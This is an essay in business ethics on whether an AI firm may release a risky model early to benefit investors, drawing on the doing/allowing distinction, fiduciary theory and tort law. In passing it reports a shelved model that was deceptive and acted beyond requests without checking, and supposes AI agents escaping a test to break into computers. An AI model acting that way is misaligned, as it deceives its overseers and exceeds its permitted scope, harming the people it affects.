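Foot counts keeping a promise as a positive duty. This fits a promise to help, like the one Kamm's bodyguard made, more naturally than a promise not to do something. If I promise to keep your secret, for example, I only have to refrain from telling anyone. A manager's duties to investors include both kinds. Looking for profitable projects is a service to them, while not stealing from the company is a restriction on the manager.

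Mejia points out that breaking a promise can also wrong people without harming them. Suppose I promise to sell you my car but sell it to my cousin instead, and the next day you find a better car for less. You are no worse off, but you can still complain about how I treated you.

An opponent of premise 4 can use this. If the firm would break its word to investors by waiting, waiting would be worse than failing to help them, and we couldn't use premise 1 to decide which duty comes first.

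### Ross on promises and injuries

In *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930), the philosopher W. D. Ross listed keeping promises and not injuring people as separate basic duties. His other duties include helping people, repairing wrongs one has done and returning favors. Ross called them "prima facie" duties, meaning that each one settles what a person ought to do unless a weightier one opposes it. When they conflict, he thought, people have to study the situation and form a judgment, which is never certain.

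Ross considered the duty not to injure people stricter than the duty to help them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), he also thought that the duty to keep promises generally outweighs the duty to promote the general good. Neither ranking compares keeping promises with not injuring people, so Ross's list of duties alone doesn't establish premise 4.

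Ross thought he could break a promise to meet a friend for some trivial purpose if that would let him prevent a serious accident or help its victims. Here the duty to help outweighs the promise. If the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them, the case for breaking the promise is even stronger when keeping it would cause the accident. But $20 billion is not a trivial sum, and this argument only covers promises that matter little compared with the accident.

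A better reason to put the duty not to harm first is that the people at risk had no part in the firm's promise to its investors. The firm could have refused to make that promise, and the investors could release the firm from it. If promises could make it permissible to harm third parties, any two people could gain permission to injure someone by agreeing to do it. But a contract killer's promise to a client does not weaken the victim's claim not to be killed.

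Even very permissive views about voluntary deals don't justify putting strangers at risk. Some philosophers defend low pay and dangerous jobs with the "non-worseness principle", which Hughes rejects. According to this principle, making a deal can't be morally worse than making no deal if the other party gains from it and consents to it, and nobody else suffers. An AI firm's investors gain and consent, but a dangerous release also endangers people outside the deal.

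Ross allowed that a very large benefit could outweigh the duty not to injure people, so someone who follows him might object that premise 4 is too strong. Perhaps a promise to investors can't justify a large risk to strangers but could justify a small one when the other reasons for and against it are nearly equal.

### The parent and the stranger

If a mother can save only one of two children drowning at opposite ends of a pier, she may save her own, and most people would think less of her if she tossed a coin. Many would let her save her own child even if two children were drowning at the other end. But if only her child is drowning, and she can get there in time only by steering her motorboat over a swimmer, she may not do it. Ross wrote that we should not in general think it justifiable to kill one person to keep another alive, and being the mother of the person saved doesn't seem to change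 that.

But these cases don't prove that her special duty counts for nothing when she would harm someone. Perhaps the duty makes her child's life count as much as two or three other lives, and even that doesn't justify killing the swimmer, since premise 1 implies that she may not kill one stranger to save two.

A better test is to keep the need the same and change who meets it. Suppose a father speeds to get his dying daughter to the hospital, which puts pedestrians in slight danger. If this is acceptable, it would be just as acceptable for a neighbor or taxi driver to drive her at the same speed. The father's relationship to her explains why he has to make the journey when a taxi driver might refuse, but not why pedestrians should put up with more danger, since the danger to them and the girl's need are the same whoever drives.

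The hardest case for this view is one where the parent would only redirect a danger. Suppose a runaway tram is heading for a man's son, and the man could switch it to a track where it would kill somebody else's son. A bystander with no tie to either boy should leave the tram alone, for the same reason as in Kamm's case with five people on each track. Many people would find it hard to condemn the father for switching it. But they might also find it hard to condemn a man who killed to save his son in a plainly impermissible way, so their sympathy may only show that the father in the tram case has an excuse. The other boy's parents would not agree that he had the right to switch the tram.

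If this is correct, special duties affect whom one may help first, but not whom one may harm. Managers may pay a dividend to their own investors instead of giving the money to flood victims. But a gain to investors can't justify more danger to the public than an equal gain to anyone else could. To test whether an early release is justified, we can imagine the $20 billion going to people with no connection to the firm. If their gain wouldn't justify the risk, the same gain to investors doesn't either. Investors' gain still counts, as any gain does, so premise 4 doesn't by itself show that the firm must wait.

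### What investors can authorize

Premise 4 can also be defended by considering where managers get their authority. The argument runs roughly as follows.

(a) Managers' authority to act for investors comes from the investors.

(b) People can't authorize an agent to do what they may not do themselves.

(c) Investors may not expose strangers to an unjustified risk of serious harm.

(d) So investors can't authorize managers to do it.

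Mejia (2021), in *Which Duties of Beneficence Should Agents Discharge on Behalf of Principals?*, supports the second step with an old maxim that whoever acts through another person acts himself. If the maxim were false, people could escape any moral limit by hiring somebody. The argument works no matter how much loyalty managers owe investors, since even complete loyalty can't give managers more authority than investors have. But the third step is about unjustified risks, and nothing in the argument shows which risks are unjustified. If investors could permissibly release the model themselves, a manager could release it for them.

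Friedman thinks managers should generally make as much money as possible while conforming to society's basic rules, including those "embodied in ethical custom". If ethical custom forbids risking strangers' lives for money, he could accept premise 4. However, his examples of managers exceeding their role include spending more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interests justify. He treats this the same way as hiring unemployed people to reduce poverty.

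These two examples differ in whether the company does harm or allows it. A company that declines to hire unemployed people usually leaves them as they were, whereas a company whose waste makes a town sick has harmed it. Friedman's own political principle gives him a reason to care about this difference. He praises free markets because nobody in them can coerce anybody else, and anyone who wouldn't benefit can stay out. People downstream from a factory can't stay out, and neither can people who might die because of an AI model.

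Goodpaster (1991), in *Business Ethics and Stakeholder Analysis*, looks for a middle way between two views of how managers should treat the people their decisions affect. Considering outsiders only as a means to the firm's goals seems to produce "business without ethics", while acting as fiduciaries for everybody seems to produce "ethics without business". In a passage that Mejia quotes, Goodpaster calls the conscience of a corporation "a logical and moral extension of the consciences of its principals", meaning its investors. On this view, an AI firm's managers can be fiduciaries for investors alone and still owe the public whatever investors owe it, such as a duty not to endanger it.

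### Which of investors' duties pass to managers

Goodpaster's view seems to imply that managers take over all of investors' duties, including charity. Mejia calls this the maximal version of shareholder primacy and thinks it goes too far. People have some latitude in how they give to charity. One shareholder may want to support refugees and another medical research, while a third may be too poor to give anything. Managers should therefore normally pass the money on to shareholders and let them decide, unless enough shareholders have agreed on a cause.

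Mejia also rejects minimal versions, such as Friedman's, using Denis Arnold's discussion of the oil company Texaco in Ecuador. Villagers there reported dead cattle, ruined crops and vanished fish, and the water they drank and bathed in contained high levels of carcinogens. According to Arnold, Texaco had complied with the law and honored its contracts, and had not deceived, robbed or coerced anyone. Minimal versions require little more than that, so by their standards Texaco did nothing wrong, but Mejia thinks no decent shareholder would feel entitled to profit from such damage.

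Mejia defends an "encompassing" version between the other two. Managers take over the duties that leave investors no latitude, such as the duty not to poison people. Since these duties bind every investor in roughly the same way, managers don't have to find out what each investor prefers. The duty not to endanger the public seems to belong in this group, because investors can disagree about how much risk is justified but aren't entitled to treat it as a matter of personal taste.

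Nien-hê Hsieh bases managers' duties on a general duty not to harm, but Mejia does not. One objection to Hsieh's approach is that businesses harm people all the time in acceptable ways. A firm may ruin a competitor by making a better product, or move a factory and leave its workers without jobs. This is a problem for an unlimited ban on harm, but less of a problem for a duty that covers only unjustified risks of serious harm. Competitors are also trying to take each other's customers, whereas the people in the release case aren't competing with anyone.

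Mejia's other objection is that some strict duties don't concern harm. Companies have a strict duty to keep their promises, and they may also have one to rescue people when they are uniquely able to do so with little sacrifice. A common example is the drug company Merck, which gave away a treatment for river blindness that patients couldn't afford. So even on Mejia's view, the duties that managers take over don't exactly match the duties not to do harm.

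Mejia describes the philosopher Joseph Heath's different argument for similar limits. Heath argues that society lets firms pursue profit because competition makes the economy efficient, so firms shouldn't profit in ways that defeat this purpose. They should compete on price and quality, bear the costs they impose on outsiders, and not lobby against rules that correct market failures.

On Heath's approach, a firm acts wrongly if it leaves the public to bear the danger from its model, but the firm may not have to wait. If bearing the cost only means paying $100 million for the ten expected deaths, perhaps through insurance for victims' families, the firm could pay and still be $19.9 billion ahead. Efficiency alone doesn't explain why killing people is different from any other expense, so anyone who thinks it is different also needs premise 1.

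### The moral minimum

John Simon, Charles Powers and Jon Gunnemann propose a simpler standard, the "moral minimum", in *The Ethical Investor* (1972). Peat (1973), in *The University Portfolio and Social Responsibility*, explains it as a duty to avoid and correct only the social injury that the company itself causes. On this view, companies have no duty to do good in the world, though individuals may.

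Peat finds the distinction useful because it makes some common arguments irrelevant. People often say that companies exist to make profits and would be bad at promoting the general welfare. Even if true, these claims only count against asking companies to do good, and don't show that a company may injure people.

Firms in competitive industries also say that they would lose business if they alone stopped a harmful practice, and that the resulting unemployment might be worse than the harm. Peat thinks one can accept this and still blame a firm for not encouraging the whole industry to change. Similarly, an AI firm that fears losing customers to a rival during six months of safety work can ask its rivals to agree on common tests, even if it would lose too much business by waiting alone.

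The book argues that shareholders have duties too. It says universities that own shares should act to prevent injuries when they can and nobody else will. It calls this the Kew Gardens principle, after the New York neighborhood where Kitty Genovese was murdered in 1964. Peat considers this the weaker part of the book. Somebody who buys existing shares from another investor, rather than newly issued ones, gives the company no money, and Peat thinks the book should have examined what being an investor involves. Still, if shareholders ought to stop their company from injuring people, they can't also be entitled to have it injure people for their benefit.

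Some writers think companies owe more than the moral minimum. Bilchitz (2026), in *Beyond a Corporate Responsibility to Respect?*, argues that companies have positive obligations to help fulfill people's fundamental rights as well as negative obligations not to violate them. Such positive obligations could strengthen the case for an early release that would bring medical care to people who lack it, but they wouldn't strengthen investors' claims, since a larger return isn't a fundamental right.

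### Duties that people choose

One reply to premise 4 is that managers' duties to investors may be stronger than the duties they owe to everyone, because managers took them on voluntarily. They asked investors for money and accepted conditions in return, but they never made any agreement with the public.

Duties we take on voluntarily often outweigh duties to help. Ross thought that we should normally pay our debts before giving money to charity, even if the charity might do more good with it. A firm that owes its lenders money shouldn't give it to flood victims instead. But the duty not to injure people isn't any weaker because nobody agreed to it. I have a duty not to set fire to my neighbors' houses even though I never promised not to, and promising someone a bonfire wouldn't weaken that duty. A firm that has publicly promised to develop AI safely has also arguably made a promise to the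 public, so it may have voluntary duties to both the public and its investors.

### Leaving acceptable risk to the law

Another reply is that elected governments should decide how much danger the public must accept. Managers know how to run a company, but they aren't chosen to represent the people at risk. Friedman thinks that people who want business to solve urgent problems without waiting for politics are trying to get undemocratically what they couldn't persuade a majority to support.

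British institutional investors once took a similar position. Mahoney (1993), in *Who's Responsible for Ethical Business?*, reports that their representative body, the Institutional Shareholders' Committee, said investors' professional and fiduciary obligations "must override" considerations of the public or national interest unless the government acts. The committee was thinking of hostile takeovers, though it put the point more generally. The position is easier to accept for takeovers than for products that might kill people.

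The reply is strongest when a regulator has examined a model with full information and decided its risks are acceptable. Managers who then refused to release it would be putting their own judgment above a fair public procedure. But legal permission isn't always enough. A driver under the speed limit still has to slow down for a child in the road, and a firm that learns of a new danger after the regulator's decision can't ignore it.

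The reply is much weaker when no law covers the risk. Mejia observes that a country may lack a law it ought to have because of corruption or because the law would be hard to put into practice. The fact that Texaco's conduct in Ecuador was legal did not make it any better. And if a firm has lobbied against safety rules, it can hardly use their absence as evidence that the public accepts the danger. Managers still have to decide what to do in the meantime, and waiting at least gives the government time to act.

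### Spending other people's money

Friedman's best-known objection is that executives who act on a social conscience are spending other people's money. If they reduce shareholders' returns for a public purpose, they are in effect taxing shareholders and deciding how to spend the proceeds, although nobody elected them to do either. A manager who wants to act on her principles may give away her own salary or resign, but she may sacrifice the firm's profits only if she owns it.

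Mejia's 2021 article answers that a manager who keeps within moral limits isn't imposing her own values on anyone. She should ask what shareholders who respected morality would want, and none of them would want her to do something wrong. This is convincing when the wrong is as clear as poisoning a village, but less so in the release case, where the danger is remote and conscientious people could disagree about whether to accept it. If half of a firm's most scrupulous shareholders would wait and half wouldn't, the manager can't decide by asking what moral shareholders want, and she will have to rely on her own judgment.

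But she would be relying on it whichever way she decided. If she taxes investors when she delays a model to benefit the public, she also taxes the public when she releases it early to benefit investors. The public didn't elect her either, whereas investors have at least some control over who runs the firm. Friedman wrote that in a free market people can do good, "but only at their own expense". By the same standard, investors shouldn't make money by putting other people at risk.

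Friedman's objection also assumes that a manager who waits is spending investors' money. That fairly describes a manager who gives the firm's savings to charity, but it is less obviously true of one who turns down a chance to make $20 billion that the firm doesn't yet have.

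## Whether pausing a project harms investors or only fails to benefit them

In the release case, investors who wait give up only $20 billion they have never had. A real pause can cost them more than a forgone gain. Their shares may fall in price, the money already spent on a model may be wasted, and a firm with less income may be unable to repay its debts. If causing such losses counts as doing harm, the firm is in the tram driver's position and couldn't use premise 1 to decide which injury to avoid.

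Whether someone has lost something or merely failed to gain it depends on the baseline we compare the outcome with. An investor could compare the value of her shares after a pause with their value last week, their value after a release, or what somebody promised her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm thinks the right baseline for doing and allowing is normally what would happen if the agent did not intervene. If the managers in the release case did nothing, the model would stay on the firm's computers and investors would not get the $20 billion. So waiting leaves investors at Kamm's baseline, and a release would lift them above it.

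### Gains that investors never had

OpenAI gave up returns when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Ray reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking with them. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. Customers would probably have paid for much the same independence that made the model worrying.

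OpenAI took nothing from its investors when it held back the model. They might have been richer if the company had released it, but they never had the money it would have earned. Someone who hopes to share a farm's profits is in the same position when the owner leaves a field unplanted because the only available seed is contaminated.

### Falling share prices

A fall in the share price looks more like a loss, because investors already own the shares. Suppose the firm in the release case will be worth $2 trillion if it releases the model now and $1.98 trillion if it waits. If everyone expects a release, the shares trade at the higher value, and news of a delay lowers their total value by $20 billion. If nobody expects a release, the shares trade at the lower value and a delay leaves them there. The firm has the same choice in both situations, and investors end up with the same amount if it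 waits. As with the disease expected to kill 600 people, only the starting point makes the delay look like a loss in one situation and a missed gain in the other.

It would be strange if the firm's duties depended on whether its share price had already risen in expectation of a release. Managers could then announce a release date early, watch the price rise, and argue that they had to keep to the date to avoid harming shareholders. A shareholder owns part of a company, not the price that other people will pay for it. If you buy a house because you expect the owner of the empty lot next door to turn it into a park, and she changes her mind, your house may lose value, but she hasn't damaged it.

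The shares may also have been overpriced before the pause. If investors wrongly believed that a model was ready, some of the fall in price only corrects their mistake.

### Money already spent and bills still to pay

Suppose the model cost $5 billion to train. Investors now have $5 billion less than on the day they invested. But the firm has spent that money whether or not it releases the model, so the pause didn't cause the loss. A release might earn the money back, but those earnings are already part of the $20 billion, so investors can't count them again.

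A pause doesn't destroy money that the firm hasn't spent. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand.

A firm must still pay some bills during a pause, though. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Mills reports that some of its agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. If a firm pays $3 billion for computers during a six-month pause while its new model earns nothing, it has $3 billion less than before. But it would also owe that money if it released the model. The pause itself adds only costs such as safety work, and the firm may be able to use the computers for testing or for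 its older models.

### Default on a lender

Lenders have a better complaint than shareholders because they are owed a fixed sum, while shareholders get whatever is left after the firm has paid its debts. The baseline for a lender is therefore the amount in the contract, and a firm that doesn't pay leaves the lender below it.

Foot would count this as breaking a promise, and so as failing in a positive duty. That seems too kind to the borrower. If I borrow your lawnmower and never return it, you will say I took it from you, not that I failed to help you. Money is a little different, because the borrower may spend it, but the lender still handed over something real and ends up without it. The damage can also spread. Mills reports Anthropic's warning that failing to meet certain obligations could put it in default on others and force it to repay debts sooner.

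Even if defaulting harms lenders, a firm may not release a dangerous model to avoid default. If a man can repay a loan only by driving a truck with failing brakes through a crowded town, he has to miss the payment. His lender can blame him for borrowing so much that he couldn't afford to stop driving. Similarly, managers who might have to pause a project should keep enough cash to survive the pause. Lenders also accept some chance of default, and presumably charge interest partly for that reason.

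### Withdrawing money that investors supplied

Investors could go further and argue that they supplied money for the firm to build and sell AI, and that managers who pause a project withdraw the use of that money. On this view, the managers resemble the enemy in McMahan's Burning Building case, who pulls away a firefighter's net that he had no right to take.

Under McMahan's rule, whether withdrawing aid does harm or merely allows it depends on who provided the aid, whether it is self-sustaining, and whether it is already working. If you phone your accountant to stop a transfer of your income to a poor village, you withdraw your own money before it has helped anyone, so you only allow the villagers to die.

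In the original version of Burning Building, the firefighter moves the net himself to catch five other people. The net stands up without him, but he provided it and it hasn't caught anyone yet, so McMahan thinks the firefighter also allows the death. His rule also implies that a doctor who unplugs one patient's respirator to save five others allows that patient's death, because the doctor provided the respirator and it needs continuing support, even though it is already working.

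An unreleased model isn't earning anything, and it would earn money only while the firm's staff kept it running. So if the managers are the ones who would provide the expected profit, then by pausing the project they only allow investors to miss it. But it is hard to say who would provide the profit, because investors paid for the model, employees built it, and customers would supply the revenue.

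McMahan allows that people can act for one another or as a team, which is why it doesn't matter whether the same firefighter or a colleague moves the net to catch the five. Managers act for investors, so a decision to pause may count as the investors' own. Investors who opposed the pause would deny this. But they left it to managers to decide when a product was ready, and disagreeing with the decision isn't enough to show that the managers exceeded their authority.

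Another weakness of the comparison with the net is that the person in McMahan's example is already falling, whereas nothing threatens an investor who merely won't get richer. The comparison works better for a firm close to bankruptcy, where income from the new model would hold off a loss that investors already face.

Rickless treats removing a barrier to an existing threat as allowing harm. He suggests that we see the enemy who moves the net as a killer only because the enemy is malicious, and that a passerby who moved it to save five people would merely allow the other person to die. Managers who pause a project for safety aren't malicious, so on his view they would only allow investors' losses, even if the money still belonged to investors. But anyone who uses Rickless's view to defend a pause must also apply it to releases. If a release only removes an obstacle for a terrorist who is already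 planning an attack, the firm merely allows the attack, and the doctrine of doing and allowing doesn't favor either side.

Quinn and Bennett count removing a barrier as doing harm. Their accounts therefore seem to imply that a firm might harm investors by shutting down a profitable model, but would only fail to benefit them by never releasing it.

Matthew Hanser puts such cases in a separate category he calls preventing people from being saved. He thinks this is normally no worse than allowing harm, but worse if the person who withdraws the resources the victim needs doesn't own them. Timothy Hall calls them "denials of resources" and thinks their moral status depends largely on who has a right to the resource. Both views make ownership important, which seems to support the investors' case.

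But when someone buys new shares from a company, her money becomes the company's, and she gets shares that she can keep or sell. Some buyers pay existing stockholders instead. Anthropic told buyers on the cover of its prospectus that it would receive nothing from the shares that existing stockholders were selling. The buyers of those shares take over the sellers' rights, but they gave the company no money that managers could withdraw.

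Hall also argues that constraints against ordinary harm come from rights people have independently of political institutions, while constraints against denying people resources do not. If he is right, investors' claims to the use of the firm's money depend on the rules under which they invested, whereas the public's claim not to be killed doesn't depend on any such rules.

Barry and Øverland classify an action as enabling harm when it is relevant to the harm but no complete causal process connects the two. If managers enabled investors' losses by shutting down a profitable model, they would need a stronger justification than if they had only failed to make investors richer. They would need a still stronger one to release a model that spread a virus by itself, since that would be doing harm. But if the danger came from a terrorist's misuse of the model, the firm might enable harm whether it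 released the model or shut it down, and would then have to compare the harms themselves.

Experiments published by Barry, Matthew Lindauer and Øverland in 2014 support this three-way division. People treated removing a barrier as distinct from both doing and allowing harm, conceptually as well as morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether such findings can settle the matter, since philosophers usually want to describe commonsense morality but accept that common judgments about particular cases can be wrong. Moral views may also affect how people classify an act, as they did in Cushman's experiments. If so, people may place removing a barrier between doing and allowing harm because they already think it is moderately bad, and the classification can't then explain why it is moderately bad.

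### Comparing investors' losses with deaths

If the investors are right that a pause harms them, the firm has to compare that harm with the harm to the public from not pausing. In the release case, the $20 billion loss is 1 percent of the firm's $2 trillion value, so someone with $50,000 in its shares would lose $500. Some investors would lose much more, and a retiree who lost all her savings might be unable to pay for medical care. Even so, the firm might later earn back the money, but it could not bring back anyone killed by the release.

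An AI firm might not be able to compensate the families of people killed in a catastrophic AI incident. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) quotes the company's warning that the insurance industry as a whole might not have "sufficient capacity" to cover such an incident.

The difference between money and lives doesn't settle the release case by itself, because the deaths are very unlikely and the $20 billion is nearly certain. At $10 million per life, plain cost-benefit analysis favors release whether we call the $20 billion a loss or a missed gain. A defender of the pause therefore needs Woollard's view that people's bodies have stronger protection than their other resources, and must also show that this protection covers small risks. The defender can also point out that investors accepted the risk of losing money.

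### What investors accepted

Anthropic was unusually frank with prospective investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, calculates that risk warnings take up about 30 percent of the IPO filing. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's statement that investing in its stock "involves a high degree of risk". Anthropic also said that its safeguards were incomplete and might fail, and that its models' capabilities might outpace its safety measures. Anyone who read this could foresee that the company might have to hold a model back.

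Still, investors can accept that AI might cause a disaster without accepting that managers will give up profits to prevent one. The better evidence that they accepted both is that buyers could see on the filing's cover that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, says the filing also shows who can pause a release, and urges investors to test whether that authority would last if the company missed a revenue target. Ortutay reports that shareholders generally don't prefer public benefit corporations, because the arrangement gives the board more power than it gives them. People who bought the shares anyway accepted that drawback.

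Mowshowitz reads the filing differently. He thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and he concludes that it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. An investor who agreed with him might be surprised if Anthropic paused alone for a long time. She would have some grounds for complaint, but not strong ones, since the company never promised to release every model on time.

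The warnings are also weaker evidence of consent for some investors than for others. People who invested before October 2026 hadn't seen this prospectus, few buyers will read 69,800 words of warnings, and someone whose pension fund bought the shares may not know that she owns any. But she has probably accepted the ordinary risks of the stock market, including product delays, which are common.

A person can be harmed by something he consented to. A fair punch hurts a boxer, but he can't complain about it because he agreed to the fight. He could still complain about a bite, which he didn't agree to. Similarly, investors who accept that a firm may lose money through caution haven't accepted that its managers may steal from them.

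The public hasn't agreed to anything similar. Chakravorti objects that Anthropic described AI's harms as possible risks to itself and left out the risks its products pose to everyone else. He says that people who have already borne AI's burdens did so "mostly without consent or return", and he proposes that the company publish a separate "Public Risk Statement". That would tell people more about the danger, but it wouldn't be evidence that they consented to it, because they can't refuse it.

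### Investors who were misled

Investors also can't accept a risk that managers hide from them. Suppose managers say that a model passed safety tests it actually failed. People buy shares at $100, and the price falls to $60 when the firm admits the truth and pauses the project. The right baseline is what the buyers would have had if the managers had been honest. They would have kept their money or paid less for the shares, so the managers have harmed them. On Foot's account, the managers started the sequence of events that led to the loss.

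However, the lie harmed the investors, and the pause only revealed it. If the managers released the model to keep the price at $100, they would endanger strangers to protect investors from the effects of their own lie. Like the woman who poisoned the tea, they have a special duty to the people they wronged, but that duty doesn't allow them to harm anyone else.

The managers should compensate the investors they deceived. If the firm pays instead, the money comes partly from its current shareholders, who may include those same investors.

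## Tort law: causing injury and failing to prevent it

Tort law covers civil wrongs other than broken contracts. In England and most American states, a driver who carelessly runs over a stranger has to pay damages, but someone who watches a stranger drown instead of throwing them a nearby life preserver normally doesn't. Vermont is one of the few states that require people to help a stranger in grave danger, and those who willfully refuse can be fined up to $100.

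The American legal scholar Francis Bohlen (1908), in *The Moral Duty to Aid Others as a Basis of Tort Liability*, thought no distinction in the common law was more fundamental than the one between misfeasance and nonfeasance. He explained the difference by the victim's position. Misfeasance is conduct that leaves the victim worse off, while nonfeasance only fails to provide a benefit, such as protection. Kamm later used a similar baseline to distinguish killing from letting die.

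### Cardozo's instrument of harm

The best-known test comes from the New York Court of Appeals' *Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928). A water company under contract to supply a city heard promptly about a fire but didn't provide enough water, and a warehouse burned down. The owner sued and lost. Judge Benjamin Cardozo asked whether the company had "launched a force or instrument of harm" or had merely refused to become an instrument for good. He concluded that it had only withheld a benefit, and that its promise to the city gave the warehouse owner no right to sue. He also worried that a duty to one owner would become a duty to everyone in the city.

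Cardozo distinguished nonfeasance from an omission that is part of something a person is actively doing. He thought people could be liable for the second kind, such as a surgeon who operates without sterilizing the instruments or a carmaker who sells a car without inspecting it properly. An AI firm that skips six months of safety work and then releases its model resembles the carmaker, so saying that it had merely failed to test would be a poor defense.

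Cardozo's test is less clear than it sounds. The water company was also acting, because it was running a waterworks, and one could say it did so carelessly. Bennett complained that Quinn's account depends on which kind of action we have in mind, and Cardozo's test has the same weakness.

### Who created the risk

The *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, in which the American Law Institute summarizes what courts have decided, avoids some of this difficulty by basing duty on whether a person's conduct created the risk. People ordinarily have a duty to take reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm. If they didn't create the risk, they ordinarily have no duty unless an exception applies.

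People who create a risk can owe this duty even if someone else's choice leads to the injury. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to find a disc jockey driving around the area. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced a car off the road and killed its driver. The station argued that it had no duty to control its listeners, but the California Supreme Court upheld the verdict against it because the contest had created the danger.

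If a terrorist used a firm's model to make a virus, the victims' families could make a similar argument. They wouldn't have to settle whether the firm did harm or only enabled it, as long as the release foreseeably made an attack more likely. But a mass murder is harder to foresee than reckless driving by teenagers, and courts sometimes decide that a deliberate crime frees people who contributed to it earlier from responsibility.

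Tort law generally imposes no duty to rescue, but it makes an exception for special relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who held the patient briefly and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and the patient killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists who know, or should know, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. An AI firm that reads a user's plans for a shooting also knows something the intended victims don't, but it isn't the user's therapist, and it may have hundreds of millions of users.

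Another exception applies to people whose earlier conduct created a risk. A driver who blamelessly knocks a pole into a dark road has to move it or try to warn other drivers while the risk remains. This is the legal counterpart of Unruh's claim that the woman who poisoned the tea has a special obligation to warn her victim. The law is clearer than Unruh's account about a firm that took every precaution, because the legal duty applies even if the earlier conduct wasn't wrongful.

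### Robinson and Tindall

The UK Supreme Court has made much the same distinction in cases about public bodies. In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018), officers trying to arrest a suspected drug dealer in a busy street knocked over a frail 76-year-old woman and fell on top of her. The court held that the police owed her a duty of care, as anyone would whose actions injured a passerby. In a 2019 case against Poole's council, the court held that the council owed no duty to two children whose neighbors had harassed them for years, because it had neither created the danger nor taken on responsibility for protecting them from it.

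The UK Supreme Court applied the distinction between causing injury and failing to prevent it to a harder case in *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police and another* (2024). In March 2014 a driver named Kendall skidded on black ice and rolled into a ditch. He phoned the police and tried to warn approaching cars. Officers cleared the debris and put up a sign, while an ambulance took Kendall away. The officers then took down the sign and left, although the ice was still there. Soon afterward another car skidded on the same ice and killed a driver named Tindall.

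Tindall's widow argued that the police had made matters worse by displacing Kendall, who might otherwise have gone on warning people (Deka Chambers, *Judgment handed down in Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police*, 2024). The court accepted that someone can make matters worse by stopping another person from helping, but only if they know, or ought to know, that they are doing so. Kendall had told the police call handler about the ice but not about his efforts to warn drivers (*Unforeseeably Making Matters Worse*, a note on the case). The court decided that the officers had no duty to protect Tindall. It said the same rule applies to private individuals (UK Human Rights Blog, *Police not liable for failing to protect someone from injury*, 2024).

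The philosophers' distinction doesn't depend in this way on what the person knows. The drivers on that road depended on Kendall for protection, not on the police, so on Kamm's view the police might have done harm by removing that protection, even unknowingly. But Kamm also imagines someone who refuses to save a life and whose example leads another rescuer to give up too. She thinks the person who refused first hasn't killed anyone, and officers who merely turn up and do too little may be more like that person.

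39 Essex Chambers' *Case Summary* (2024) lists other exceptions for people who have special control over the source of a danger or who have assumed responsibility for protecting the victim. The leading example of control is *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), in which officers in charge of young offenders allegedly went to bed and left them unsupervised. The offenders took a yacht and damaged another, and the House of Lords held that the officers owed the damaged yacht's owner a duty of care. A firm whose AI agents escape from a test and break into somebody's computers is in a similar position, except that the firm also made the agents.

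A firm's promises could also create a duty to act. If an AI firm said it would monitor its model for faults, and a hospital dropped its own checks as a result, the firm could hardly argue that the monitoring was voluntary and that it was free to stop.

### How much care the law requires

A duty of care is only a duty to be reasonably careful. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that would cost less than the possible loss multiplied by its probability. In the release case, the precaution costs $20 billion and the expected loss is $100 million, so by Hand's formula the firm would not be negligent if it released the model now, even if the release killed a million people.

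Tort law uses the distinction between doing and allowing harm to decide whether the firm has to take care at all. Unlike the doctrine of doing and allowing, the formula then gives no extra weight to deaths the firm would cause.

Courts seldom tell juries to do this calculation, and juries may dislike companies that do it. In 1978 a California jury ordered Ford to pay $125 million in punitive damages after a Pinto's fuel tank caught fire in a collision. The jury had heard that Ford knew of inexpensive ways to make the car safer. The judge reduced the sum to $3.5 million. But the improvements were so cheap that Ford might have been found negligent under Hand's formula too, so the verdict doesn't show that jurors would make a company spend $2 billion to avoid each expected death.

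A company engaged in an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting, has to pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes applying this rule to the development of advanced AI. But a million deaths at $10 million each would cost $10 trillion, five times what the firm in the release case is worth. The firm can't pay more than it has, so the prospect of damages deters it far less than the danger warrants. Weil therefore suggests making firms pay punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes.

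### Purely financial losses

In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), workmen carelessly dug through a cable and cut off the power to an English steelworks. The outage spoiled some metal in the furnace, and the company recovered £368 for the damage and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It also lost £1,767 in profit because it couldn't process four more batches while the power was off. The Court of Appeal refused to award that sum because the loss didn't result from damage to anything the company owned.

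American courts usually reach similar results. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015 drove thousands of people from their homes, local businesses sued over the customers they had lost. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the businesses couldn't recover purely financial losses in a negligence claim.

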